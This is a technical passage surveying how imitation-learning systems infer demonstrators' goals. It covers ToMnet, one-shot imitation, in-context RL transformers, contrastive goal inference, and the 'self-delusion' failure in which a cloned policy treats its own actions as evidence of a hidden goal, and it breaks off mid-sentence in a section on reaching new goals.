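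Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to represent what others want and believe. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of artificial agents it had not encountered before. ToMnet only observes and never acts, but part of its training loss is the cloning loss. The network has three parts:

1. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors together to form a character embedding.
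2. The mental state net summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. It also predicts which objects the agent will consume and which squares it will visit.

Adding up the episodes resembles Bayes' rule, in which each independent episode adds its own term to the log-probability of a goal.

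In the first experiments with goals, agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with random walls and four colored objects. Consuming any object ended the episode. Each agent strongly preferred one object and planned the best route to it. Given one past episode, ToMnet could predict the agent's behavior on a new grid. When it received only one step from each past episode, its predictions improved as the number of episodes grew.

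The character embedding in these experiments could be as small as two numbers. When plotted, the embeddings clustered by the agents' preferred object, even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action. Training on behavior with mixed goals, grouped by agent but without goal labels, was therefore enough to make a network represent the goal. The conditions were favorable, since the preference affected choices on every grid and there were only four possible preferred objects.

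ToMnet also learned to treat some outcomes as weak evidence of a goal. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave 20% of the agents a large penalty for moving, so those agents usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had taken a long route to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek that object again from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had consumed the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would choose a nearby object again. Hindsight relabeling would treat the consumed object as the goal in both cases.

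### New agents with familiar goals

The largest goal experiment replaced the planners with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Blind agents received only their previous action and reward, while sighted agents saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves, either with or without memory. Combining these three kinds with four preferred objects and ten random seeds gave 120 training agents. Every agent earned the most reward by visiting a subgoal and then consuming its preferred object. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on another 120 agents, built from ten new seeds.

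Each held-out agent preferred one of the same four objects that the training agents had preferred. The researchers created these preferences by swapping the objects in a trained network's input, so that an agent that had sought blue objects now sought pink ones. A predictor that chose from a list of four objects could have done equally well, so the experiment doesn't test whether ToMnet can infer an unseen goal.

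The results do show where the evidence about the goal came from. These are the average losses on held-out agents, in nats:

| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Objects consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| With both, but another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 |

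The loss on the next action was almost the same for the training agents, at 0.72. ToMnet's predictions of which object an agent would consume depended mostly on the agent's past episodes, and the current episode improved them little. Giving ToMnet another agent's character embedding made its predictions much worse than giving it no embedding, which is good evidence that it relied on what it had inferred about the individual agent.

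That inference covered the kind of agent as well as its goal. With these agents, an embedding of two numbers was too small to train well, and Rabinowitz and colleagues couldn't find a clear structure in one with eight. They added a penalty on the information in the embedding, like the one in a variational autoencoder, and gradually raised its weight from 0 to 0.01. Four of the eight dimensions collapsed. Two of the others separated the agents by kind, and the remaining two by preferred object. For blind agents, the dimensions for the preferred object stayed at the prior, presumably because an agent that can't see the objects gives little sign of which one it prefers.

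The penalty thus helped to separate what agents wanted from how they behaved, but training did not label which dimensions represented the goal. The researchers identified them by coloring the plot with the agents' known preferences. ToMnet also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not planned. The groups differed in style, with one following walls on the left and the other following walls on the right.

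An agent's false beliefs can make its goal harder to infer. In another experiment, the objects sometimes changed places when an agent reached the subgoal. An agent that couldn't see the change at first kept heading for the place where its preferred object had been. An observer that knows the new layout could mistake this for a preference for whatever is there now. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet learned to allow for such false beliefs just by predicting behavior.

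### Pairs of demonstrations

One-shot imitation goes further than ToMnet, because the network has to carry out the task it has inferred. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a policy on pairs of demonstrations of the same task from different starting positions. The policy receives the whole of one demonstration, $d$, and has to predict the actions in the other, $d'$. For discrete actions, the loss is

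$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\;\mathbb{E}_{d,\,d'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\in d'}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o, d)\big]$$

where $o$ is the current observation. The pairing takes the place of a goal label. The best way to lower this loss is to extract from $d$ whatever the two demonstrations have in common.

In a simple version, a point had to reach one of up to ten landmarks, whose positions changed from trial to trial. With ten landmarks and new demonstrations, a plain recurrent network succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% on demonstrations and starting positions from its training data. A network designed to use the demonstration to weight the landmarks succeeded 85.9% of the time. A third network, which also weighted the landmarks but received only the demonstration's final state, succeeded every time. Training on the pairs rewarded inferring the task, but the networks did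 so reliably only when their architecture treated the landmarks as a list of candidates.

The main experiment included unseen goals. A simulated arm stacked two to ten blocks into towers, and each layout was a separate task. Duan and colleagues trained the imitator on 140 layouts and tested it on 43 others. The demonstrator was a program that sometimes failed.

| Stacking steps | Cloned policy, training layouts | Cloned policy, new layouts | Demonstrator, new layouts |
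|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.7% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 65.4% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| 6 | 52.4% | 46.5% | 49.4% |
| 7 | 37.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| 8 | – | 24.0% | 29.0% |

The policy did about as well on new layouts as on training layouts, and almost as well as the demonstrator. It also rarely seemed to mistake the goal, building a wrong layout in at most 1.1% of trials across both sets, regardless of the number of steps. Handling errors, such as knocking a block off the table, ended 58.4% of the eight-step trials. The count of wrong layouts may be too low, because a trial that ends early can't produce one.

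However, the policy may not have needed to infer the finished layout. Each new layout combines familiar steps, placing one block on another, in a new way, and the demonstration shows every step in order. During one six-step task, the network's attention concentrated on about six moments in the demonstration. The network could therefore find the moment that matched the current state of the blocks and copy the next step.

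Duan and colleagues also trained a policy that received only the final state, which fully specifies the layout. Its success rate on new five-step layouts was 51.9%, compared with 65.9% for a policy trained the same way on whole demonstrations. It also built the wrong layout more often, in up to 4.3% of trials. Duan and colleagues suggest that the policy had trouble working out which block to stack first.

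Every training demonstration succeeded, so the outcome always matched the goal. Nothing in training would teach the policy to infer the intended layout from a demonstration that ended with a block in the wrong place.

### When rewards reveal the goal

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns from samples of experience instead of demonstrations. Each training example comes from a task, such as reaching a hidden goal square. The transformer receives a sample of states, actions and rewards from that task, and a separate state for which it learns to predict the best action. A solver that knows the task supplies the correct action.

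Lee and colleagues trained a transformer in a 10-by-10 room where only the goal square gives a reward. They used 80 goal squares for training and the other 20 for testing. When the transformer was given a sample of random movements with an average total reward of 1.1, its own total reward averaged 61.5. If the sample included a step onto the goal, the transformer went straight there. When the sample came from an expert, the transformer was nearly optimal.

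These were unseen goals, since neither the training samples nor the training answers were for those 20 tasks. But the transformer could identify the goal from the rewards. In a random sample, the actions reveal nothing about the goal, because nobody chose them with the goal in mind. Lee and colleagues call a sample compliant if this holds for every action:

$$p(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1}, \text{task}) = p(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1})$$

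Here $D_{i-1}$ is the part of the sample before action $a_i$. A demonstrator who knows the goal breaks this condition, which is why an observer can infer the goal from the demonstrator's actions. The imitator's own actions don't reflect any such knowledge of the goal, so treating them as a demonstrator's causes separate problems.

Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when the condition fails. In a task with five options that give random rewards, they trained one transformer on samples that met the condition and another on samples in which an expert had chosen the best option unusually often. The second transformer tended to avoid options that appeared rarely in a sample, while the first did not. In the expert-biased samples, how often an option appeared was evidence of its value, so the transformer learned to use it. Whether a network uses choices as evidence therefore depends on whether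 they were informative in its training data.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and a slightly modified procedure, the transformer behaves like posterior sampling. This method draws a task from the posterior, given the sample, and then acts optimally for that task. Their bound on its losses grows with a constant $\mathcal{C}$ that satisfies

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(\text{task})}{p_{\text{train}}(\text{task})} \le \mathcal{C}$$

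for every task. A goal square that never appeared in training has probability zero in the denominator, so the bound doesn't cover the 20 held-out squares. The transformer's success on them must come from how the network generalizes, and it had the advantage of training on four-fifths of all possible goals.

### Practicing goals before seeing a demonstration

Contrastive Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL) does without demonstrations until training is over. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, have the imitator explore a simulator and set its own goals. Training repeats three steps:

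1. Choose as the goal a state that the imitator has rarely visited.
2. Try to reach it, and use the attempt to improve a goal-conditioned policy.
3. Train a separate inference network to recover the goal from the attempt.

The imitator set the goal itself, so the correct answer in the third step is always known. After training, the inference network estimates the goal behind a single demonstration, and the policy pursues that goal without further learning.

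Goal inference has to allow for how hard each state is to reach. A person with a stiff lock spends most of a recording outside the door but wants to be inside. For a demonstrator who acts somewhat randomly but favors trajectories with more reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\,\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t)\big)}{Z_g}$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for reaching goal $g$. The term $Z_g$ adds up the exponentiated rewards for that goal over all possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the world's responses make them. It is large for goals that are easy to reach. Dividing by it means that time spent in an easily reached state counts for less.

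Wantlin and colleagues use a world with two states to show how imitation can fail without this correction. The demonstrator starts in the first state and can either stay there or try to move to the second, which works half of the time. Nobody can leave the second state. A demonstrator who wants to be in the second state keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the demonstrator spends on average two-thirds of its weighted time in the first state. Forward-backward representations, a method that infers rewards from time spent in each state, therefore identifies the first state as the goal, and the imitator stays there.

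CIRL never calculates $Z_g$. When a goal is hard to reach, the imitator also spends a lot of time elsewhere in its own attempts, and the inference network learns to associate such attempts with that goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove that this gives the correct distribution over goals under their assumptions, which include a policy trained to optimality.

In simulated tasks such as moving a four-legged robot or pushing an object, CIRL earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than forward-backward representations did, even when those representations were learned from the demonstrator's own data. But these tasks only weakly tested the correction for difficulty, because the demonstrators could reach their goals and stay there, so the last state of a demonstration usually revealed the goal. CIRL's policy also scored well when it took that last state as the goal. An example with the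 four-legged robot is better evidence of inference, because the estimated goal became more precise as the network observed more of the demonstration.

Goals can include velocities as well as places. Wantlin and colleagues used such goals to imitate robots that had learned to run forward, jump or flip, and CIRL again did better than earlier methods. But someone has to choose which variables a goal can include.

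CIRL's ability to infer goals comes from a dedicated network and labeled practice, not from demonstrations with mixed goals. The network also relies on the assumption that demonstrators pursue a goal in the same way as the imitator. This assumption was fair in the goal-reaching tests because the demonstrators had learned through a closely related method.

### Demonstrators with habits

People often take routes that an efficient planner would not predict. *GRAIL* gives the example of someone who walks to either a grocery store in the northeast or a workplace in the southeast. The walk to the store takes equally long whether they go north or east first, but they always go north first, through a park. So when they set off east, they are probably going to work. An observer who assumes only that people take efficient routes would consider both destinations about equally likely.

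Because *GRAIL* learns a separate policy for each goal from sorted demonstrations, it can capture such habits. It scores the first part of a new trajectory under each policy:

$$\text{score}_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \big\lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

and picks the goal with the highest score. In a grid version of the park example, it identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of a path. A recognizer that learned efficient behavior for each goal, without using demonstrations, performed at about chance level. CIRL's inference network would presumably have similar trouble with this walker, since it learns from efficient practice.

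The advantage was smaller in other conditions. The cloned policies had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the recognizer that assumed efficiency, when there were six possible goals, the demonstrators made unnecessary turns, and the methods used the first 30% of each path. When the demonstrators were efficient, the recognizer did better, with a score of 0.87 compared with 0.79 for the cloned policies. The tests were small, with seven training demonstrations and three test demonstrations per goal.

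People do the sorting and list the candidate goals, so all that remains to infer is which known goal fits best. The scores rank the goals but are not calibrated probabilities.

### Demonstrations from another robot

An imitator can't copy the actions of a demonstrator with a different body, so inferring the goal is useful for acting as well as for prediction. *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) had one robot arm imitate videos of another. The system uses compressed image representations designed for predicting what comes next.

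The part that infers goals receives the imitator's current camera image and two frames from the video, one slightly later than the other. It outputs $\hat z$, a representation of what the imitator's own camera should show after the same amount of progress. A planner then searches for actions that lead there, and the system moves on to the next part of the video once the robot is close enough.

Training uses recordings of both robots doing the same task, aligned in time, and minimizes

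$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert \hat z - z_{k+n} \big\rVert^2$$

where $z_{k+n}$ represents what the imitator's camera recorded $n$ steps later. The pairs therefore supply the correct answer, including for the difference in appearance between the robots. Using the later video frame directly as the goal failed on every task.

*Demo-JEPA* compares its method with VPP, which acts on features from a video prediction model, and XSkill, which matches videos to a set of learned skills. It also tests the planner with the true future images from the imitator's own camera, which would not be available in practice.

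| Tasks | VPP | XSkill | Demo-JEPA | Planner with true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar | 47% | 39% | 31% | 34% |
| Simulated, paired videos but no action training | 28% | 17% | 45% | 55% |
| Simulated, unseen | 4% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Real, familiar | 65% | 45% | 43% | 55% |
| Real, paired videos but no action training | 53% | 40% | 55% | 58% |
| Real, unseen | 0% | 5% | 25% | 28% |

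On unseen tasks, such as closing a laptop or removing the lid from a pot, *Demo-JEPA* did far better than the other two methods. It did almost as well as the planner with the true goal, so most of its failures there probably came from carrying out the task, as in the block-stacking experiments. On familiar tasks, VPP did better than both *Demo-JEPA* and the planner with the true goal.

Variety in the training tasks seemed to matter more than the number of demonstrations per task. When the researchers kept all the tasks but only 20% of the paired recordings for each, success on unseen simulated tasks was 27%. When they kept only 20% of the tasks, it was 18%. The difference was smaller when they kept half the data, with 29% success using half the recordings for each task and 25% using half the tasks.

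The goals in *Demo-JEPA* are short-range, like the end states of short windows of play. The later video frame already shows what the other robot achieved, so the system must translate that outcome from one body to another but doesn't have to infer the demonstrator's ultimate goal. If the other robot dropped a cup by accident, the system would presumably predict a dropped cup as the goal.

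## What goes wrong when an imitator reads a goal into its own actions?

Once an imitator starts to act, the history contains its own actions, which it chose without knowing the goal.

Suppose a robot has to guide visitors out of the building with the corridor, and each visitor needs a particular exit. The robot is trained to predict recordings of human guides who knew which exit each visitor needed. The robot isn't told, so it first leans left or right at random. If it leans left, it then turns left with probability 0.86, just as if a guide had leaned left. But its lean was a guess, so the visitor is still equally likely to need either exit.

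Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. The model treats an action that it generated as evidence about something that only the demonstrator knew.

### Two boxes

In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings that omit the location correctly learns that demonstrators open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the model has to choose, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

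The model fits its data perfectly, so neither more recordings nor a larger network would correct this prediction. Treating the model's own action as an intervention would. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. For example, a thermometer's reading is evidence of a room's temperature because the temperature causes the reading. If someone warms the bulb with a hand, the reading stops being evidence about the room. Likewise, the prize's location caused the demonstrator's choice of box, but it doesn't affect the imitator's coin toss. The imitator can learn where the prize is only from what it finds in the box.

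### The posterior with and without the action term

Swamy and colleagues express the difference as two posteriors over the hidden context. With the goal $g$ as that context, behavioral cloning learns

$$p_{\text{off}}(g \mid h_t) \propto p(g) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, g)\, P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, g)$$

while an imitator that has chosen all the past actions itself should use

$$p_{\text{on}}(g \mid h_t) \propto p(g) \prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, g)$$

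The subscripts stand for off-policy and on-policy. The off-policy formula is the mixture predictor's update, and it is correct for recordings because a demonstrator took every action in them. The on-policy formula drops the factor $\pi_E$, the probability that a demonstrator with goal $g$ would have taken the action. It keeps the other factor because the world's response to an action can still reveal the goal. If a demonstrator acts first and the imitator takes over, the product should include $\pi_E$ only for the demonstrator's steps.

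### Five levers

The lever problem that Swamy and colleagues took from Ortega and colleagues shows how much this factor can matter. Suppose a demonstrator has five levers and pulls the correct one 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The right-or-wrong signal after each pull is false 30% of the time.

The imitator's first pull is random, so it is wrong four times out of five. Suppose the signal is bad. The off-policy posterior counts the pull itself as evidence, which favors the pulled lever over any other single lever by 0.9 to 0.025, or 36 to 1. The bad signal counts against the pulled lever by only 7 to 3, so the net odds are still 36 × 3/7, or about 15 to 1, in its favor. The on-policy posterior counts only the signal, so the odds are 7 to 3 against that lever.

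If the imitator keeps pulling the same lever and the signal stays bad, the two posteriors move further apart:

| Bad signals in a row | Probability that this lever is correct, counting own pulls as evidence | Chance of pulling it again | Probability that this lever is correct, counting signals only | Chance of pulling it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 72% | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 98% | 89% | 4% | 6% |
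| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | 2% | 4% |

Each failure makes the deluded imitator more confident, because each failure comes with another pull. Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition latching.

In tests at many combinations of demonstrator error and signal error, with 2,000 pulls per episode, the imitator with the on-policy posterior matched the demonstrator everywhere except where the signal was wrong exactly half of the time. The imitator with the off-policy posterior also matched the demonstrator at some combinations, but at others it could pick a lever at random and pull it forever, for a success rate of one in five. The boundary between these two regions was sharp, so a slight change in either error rate could move the imitator from one to the other.

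The odds indicate roughly where the boundary lies. A bad signal outweighs the pull only if

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}} > \frac{(K-1)(1-\varepsilon_{\text{exp}})}{\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}$ is the signal's error rate, $\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}$ the demonstrator's, and $K$ the number of levers. With five levers and a demonstrator who errs 10% of the time, the right side is 36, so the signal has to be wrong less than once in 37 pulls. Above that rate, an imitator that has settled on a wrong lever becomes more confident in it on average, and below that rate it becomes less confident. (Swamy and colleagues also made the imitator pull a different lever from the one it had chosen some of the time, which would shift the boundary slightly.)

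A more careless demonstrator is therefore safer to clone in this problem. If the demonstrator errs 40% of the time, cloning is safe as long as the signal is wrong no more than one time in seven. Ortega and colleagues used such a demonstrator with a signal that was wrong 25% of the time, which is above that limit. They printed three runs of 20 pulls for each way of treating past actions. When the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence, one run settled on the correct lever and two on a wrong one. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the correct lever.

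These imitators applied Bayes' rule exactly, so the runs don't show that a trained network would behave the same way. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network to imitate Ortega and colleagues' demonstrator, using unlimited new recordings. On the demonstrator's own episodes, the network's predictions closely matched those of the ideal off-policy predictor. When the network chose the levers itself, it performed much worse than the demonstrator, again in line with that predictor. The network therefore learned the delusion even though training worked as intended.

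### When the problem vanishes

The delusion can occur only when a variable is hidden from the imitator. If a sign above the corridor shows which exit the visitor needs, the robot's own lean provides no further evidence about the exit, and the two posteriors agree. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be like this, or close enough for the effect to be negligible.

Reading a goal into its own actions also does the imitator no harm if the goal existed only in the demonstrators' heads and nothing in the imitator's situation makes one goal correct. The world's responses then don't depend on $g$, so an imitator that samples each action from the best predictor produces every trajectory exactly as often as the demonstrators did. In the original corridor, the imitator's turns match its leans as often as people's do because it reads a goal into its own lean.

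The guide robot is different because the visitor's needs make one exit correct. The delusion still does no harm until the robot gets real evidence, because without evidence no policy could choose the right exit more than half of the time. Harm comes when the visitor objects to the robot's lean toward one exit and the robot gives its own guess more weight than the objection. As in the lever problem, the amount of harm depends on how consistent the demonstrator is compared with the world's responses. Vuorio and colleagues calculated this for a range of cases and found that cloning fails when the responses are noisy and the demonstrator is comparatively consistent.

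Removing past actions from the input would prevent the error, but the imitator would then receive only the current state, so it couldn't learn from the signals that followed its earlier actions.

### Asking the demonstrator

Training can teach the on-policy posterior without anyone writing it down. Ortega and colleagues' method, counterfactual teaching, works as follows:

1. Draw a goal and reveal it to the demonstrator but not to the imitator.
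2. Have the imitator predict the demonstrator's next action, then take an action drawn from that prediction.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done, and score the prediction against the answer.
4. Let the world respond to the imitator's action, add both to the history, and repeat.

In cloning, a network lowers its loss by treating the actions in the history as evidence about the goal. Here the loss is the same, but the actions in the history are the imitator's own, and they carry no information about the goal beyond what the world's earlier responses had already revealed. A network that treats them as evidence therefore predicts the demonstrator's answers less accurately, so training teaches it not to.

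The procedure closely resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older algorithm that runs the imitator, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state the imitator reaches, and retrains on the answers. DAgger was designed to correct imitators that drift into unfamiliar states. Ortega and colleagues point out that such correction becomes less necessary as the imitator's predictions improve. But when the goal is hidden, the procedure is still necessary no matter how much data or capacity the imitator has.

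Swamy and colleagues prove guarantees for problems where a long enough history reveals the context. With DAgger, the imitator's average shortfall over a very long episode is at most its remaining error at late steps times what it loses while recovering from a mistake. The guarantee for cloning adds up errors from every step, so early guesses can count against the imitator for the rest of the episode.

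They also tested both methods on a simulated two-legged runner with a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The demonstrator knew the target, while the imitator learned only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Each method started from 25 recordings. The cloned policy did worse on average with a five-step history than with only the current state. The policy trained with DAgger showed no sharp decline when given the same history. The pattern was similar for a four-legged robot that learned its target speed after 200 steps.

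The cause of the first result is uncertain. Vuorio and colleagues ran the two-legged task with unlimited recordings and found that cloning with history did as well as DAgger. They suggest that Swamy and colleagues' cloned policy may have had too few recordings, in which case the problem would be ordinary drift rather than a delusion about the target. A gap between the two methods appeared when they randomized the too-fast-or-too-slow signal 20% of the time. This agrees with the lever calculation, in which the imitator gives more weight to its own actions when the signal is noisier.

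### Learning from the world's responses

Querying demonstrators is expensive, but Ortega and colleagues explain why old recordings can't replace it. If the imitator's first action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the imitator's action doesn't help, because its demonstrator may have had a different goal. They left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem.

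Vuorio and colleagues' method, deconfounded imitation, needs no demonstrator during training but does let the imitator act. It has three parts:

1. The imitator acts in the environment, and an encoder learns to summarize the history as a latent variable that helps to predict the world's next response. The imitator doesn't know the context, so its actions can't reveal it, and the encoder learns to rely on the responses.
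2. The encoder processes the demonstrators' recordings, and a policy learns to predict their actions from the state and the inferred latent variable.
3. In use, the imitator alternates between updating the latent variable and acting on it.

In the lever task, the method learned the ideal on-policy behavior. Vuorio and colleagues also tested three control tasks with added noise: the two-legged runner, a four-legged robot with a hidden destination, and a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. Cloning with memory did much worse on all three than an imitator that was given the context. Deconfounded imitation matched DAgger on two of them and came close on the third.

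GAIL also learns while acting, so in theory it should avoid the delusion too. In these tests it beat cloning on the lander but did worse on the other two tasks. On the levers, it failed to reproduce the demonstrator's choices because a policy that always makes the same choice can maximize the reward GAIL learns, even when the demonstrator's choices vary.

Deconfounded imitation can infer a goal only if the goal affects what the imitator observes. The four-legged robot, for example, received a noisy reading of the direction and distance to its destination. If visitors never reacted to the guide robot, the encoder would have nothing to learn from, and its estimate would stay at even odds, which would at least reflect the lack of evidence accurately. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many, each infinitely long and covering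 every action in every state.

### What an informed demonstrator never shows

Correcting an imitator in the states it reaches teaches it not to treat its own actions as evidence of the goal, but doesn't teach it to look for real evidence. For example, if a guide who already knows which exit a visitor needs corrects a robot, the corrections never include asking the visitor, even when the robot should ask.

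Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied a milder form of this gap with simulated walking robots. The demonstrator knew the robot's exact state, while the imitator received only the last three camera images. In their theoretical model, imitation can compete with reinforcement learning when the robot's movements are predictable, but randomness in the movements can cause an error that no amount of training removes. In their experiments, imitation became less competitive as they added more noise to the motors. Corrections work well when the history nearly reveals what the demonstrator knows, and this condition also applies when the hidden information is a goal rather than the robot's state.

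*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language students that learn from a teacher's predictions on the students' own answers. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part of an image, while the student receives the whole image and has to search for the same detail, which may be tiny. The students came from four published methods and had about 4 billion parameters each. They answered "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while the students used it on 7% to 59% of questions.

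These students had learned to answer as confidently as the teacher without having its evidence, and they did so without latching. To fix this, Dai and colleagues added a reward for zooming in on the right region and trained the model to zoom when it would otherwise fail. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.75% to 82.24%, and the model kept using the zoom tool on 87% of questions. An imitator that doesn't know the goal would similarly need some reward for finding it out.

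### Large sequence models

A language model's context mixes text from users with text the model generated. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions, but ordinary pretraining teaches it to treat all text as evidence about an author. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text, and the model continues as though the guess came from someone who knew the answer.

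Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small transformer trained on games with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the demonstrators knew them. The transformer learned to predict that the lock would open once a player had finished setting the switches. When it played, it had to guess the five changing settings, but it still predicted that the lock would open. The KL divergence between its predictions and the true chance of success was 1.39. After further training on its own games, with failures marked, the divergence was 0.18.

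The transformer's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It no longer treated its guesses as established facts, but it still lacked the values of the five hidden settings. Douglas and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback may reduce delusions in language models in the same way, since it also trains models on their own outputs.

Larger models make related mistakes. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of button presses and rewards. They generated the presses at random, then repeated the last one up to 100 times, so a button's frequency was no evidence of its value. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button's reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, though it settled too early on the best button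 it had seen. The researchers suspect that the bias toward frequent actions comes from supervised pretraining.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly reports that language models make more errors when their context contains their earlier errors. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped a great deal because the task didn't depend on older turns, but an imitator that needs old evidence about a goal would lose it this way. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of earlier errors doesn't depend on the model's size, and letting the model reason before it answers removes it.

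Robot policies can have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that past actions predicted later ones much less strongly in modern diffusion policies with long histories than in demonstrators, so these policies weren't latching onto their own earlier actions. They may also be missing information about the goal that a demonstrator's earlier actions could provide.

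The experiments on large language models don't isolate delusions about goals. Schmied and colleagues' button experiment comes closest, because one button is best and the model has to work out which. But a model that just copies common actions would choose the same buttons as one that mistook its own presses for an expert's.

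## Can an imitator reach goals that no demonstration pursued?

A user can state a goal so that the imitator doesn't have to infer one, but this helps only if the policy can act on the command. Nobody in the corridor recordings headed for the hatch in the floor, so training doesn't determine what a policy would do when told to leave through it.

The difficulty depends on how the new goal differs from the demonstrated ones. It may lie between two demonstrated values, such as a running speed of 2 meters per second after demonstrations at 1 and 3. It may also combine familiar parts in a new way, lie beyond the demonstrated range, or, like the hatch, be a kind of goal that the demonstrations didn't include.

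### Between demonstrated values

Suppose a goal-conditioned policy receives the exit as a number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and builders then open a door halfway between the two. If the policy's output changes smoothly with its input, it will probably walk straight ahead when given 0, which is now correct. This is the same average that sent the squared-error cloner into the wall. The policy has learned nothing about doors, and it would fail if the new one were around a corner. Play-LMP's test goals were also close to goals in its training data.

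*Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) tested interpolation and extrapolation separately. In one task, a simulated robot ran at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 meters per second, with five demonstrations around each speed. For the interpolation test, the imitator learned from the runs at 1, 3 and 5 and had to produce runs at 2 and 4. It never received the speeds as labels.

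Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), extends InfoGAIL with a continuous code of two numbers. InfoGAIL rewards any behavior that reveals the code, including behavior that has nothing to do with the task. GSD tries to confine the differences to situations that matter for the task:

1. It splits the discriminator's score into a part that is the same for every code, $f(s,a)$, and a part that depends on the code. A penalty keeps the second part small, so $f$ has to account for as much of the demonstrators' behavior as possible.
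2. It treats $f$, which lies between 0 and 1, as a measure of relevance to the task.
3. It limits how much the inferred code $\mu$ may change when the imitator moves from one state-action pair to the next:

$$\lVert \mu(s,a) - \mu(s',a') \rVert \le \lambda\, d\, f(s',a')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two pairs and $\lambda$ is a constant. Entering an irrelevant region barely changes the inferred code, so the policy gains little from it. GSD also relaxes the limit when the first pair is irrelevant.

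To test each target speed, the researchers drew 50 random codes, ran the policy with each, and kept the run closest to the target. GSD missed by an average of 0.052 meters per second, compared with 0.063 for InfoGAIL. A version of InfoGAIL whose discriminator also received the code did slightly better than GSD, at 0.049.

Much of this accuracy comes from the search. A robot that picked its speed at random between 1 and 5 would come within about 0.04 of the target in 50 tries, and with only 10 codes, GSD's average miss was 0.226. The result shows that the imitator can run at speeds nobody demonstrated, but not that a user could request a particular speed. Sreeramdass and colleagues also tuned every version of InfoGAIL, including GSD, on the test speeds, which probably makes all of their errors smaller than they would be on new speeds.

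Practice in a simulator wasn't always necessary. In a driving task where the car had to change lanes at various distances behind another car, a diffusion policy and a Behavior Transformer, both trained only on recordings, interpolated about as well as GSD. They did worse on running and on placing objects. So an imitator can produce behavior between the demonstrated values without representing what the demonstrators wanted, provided that the right action changes gradually with the goal.

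### A new combination of familiar parts

In a small town, one road leads east from A to B and another leads north from A to D. A third leads north from B to C. Some demonstrations go from A to B, some from A to D and some from B to C. The user asks the imitator to go from A to C.

| Start | Goal | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | East |
| A | D | North |
| B | C | North |
| A | C | None |

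Demonstrators did pursue C, so the destination itself is familiar. Only the pair of start and goal is new. If $n(s,a,g)$ is the number of times the recordings contain action $a$ in state $s$ on the way to $g$, goal-conditioned cloning minimizes

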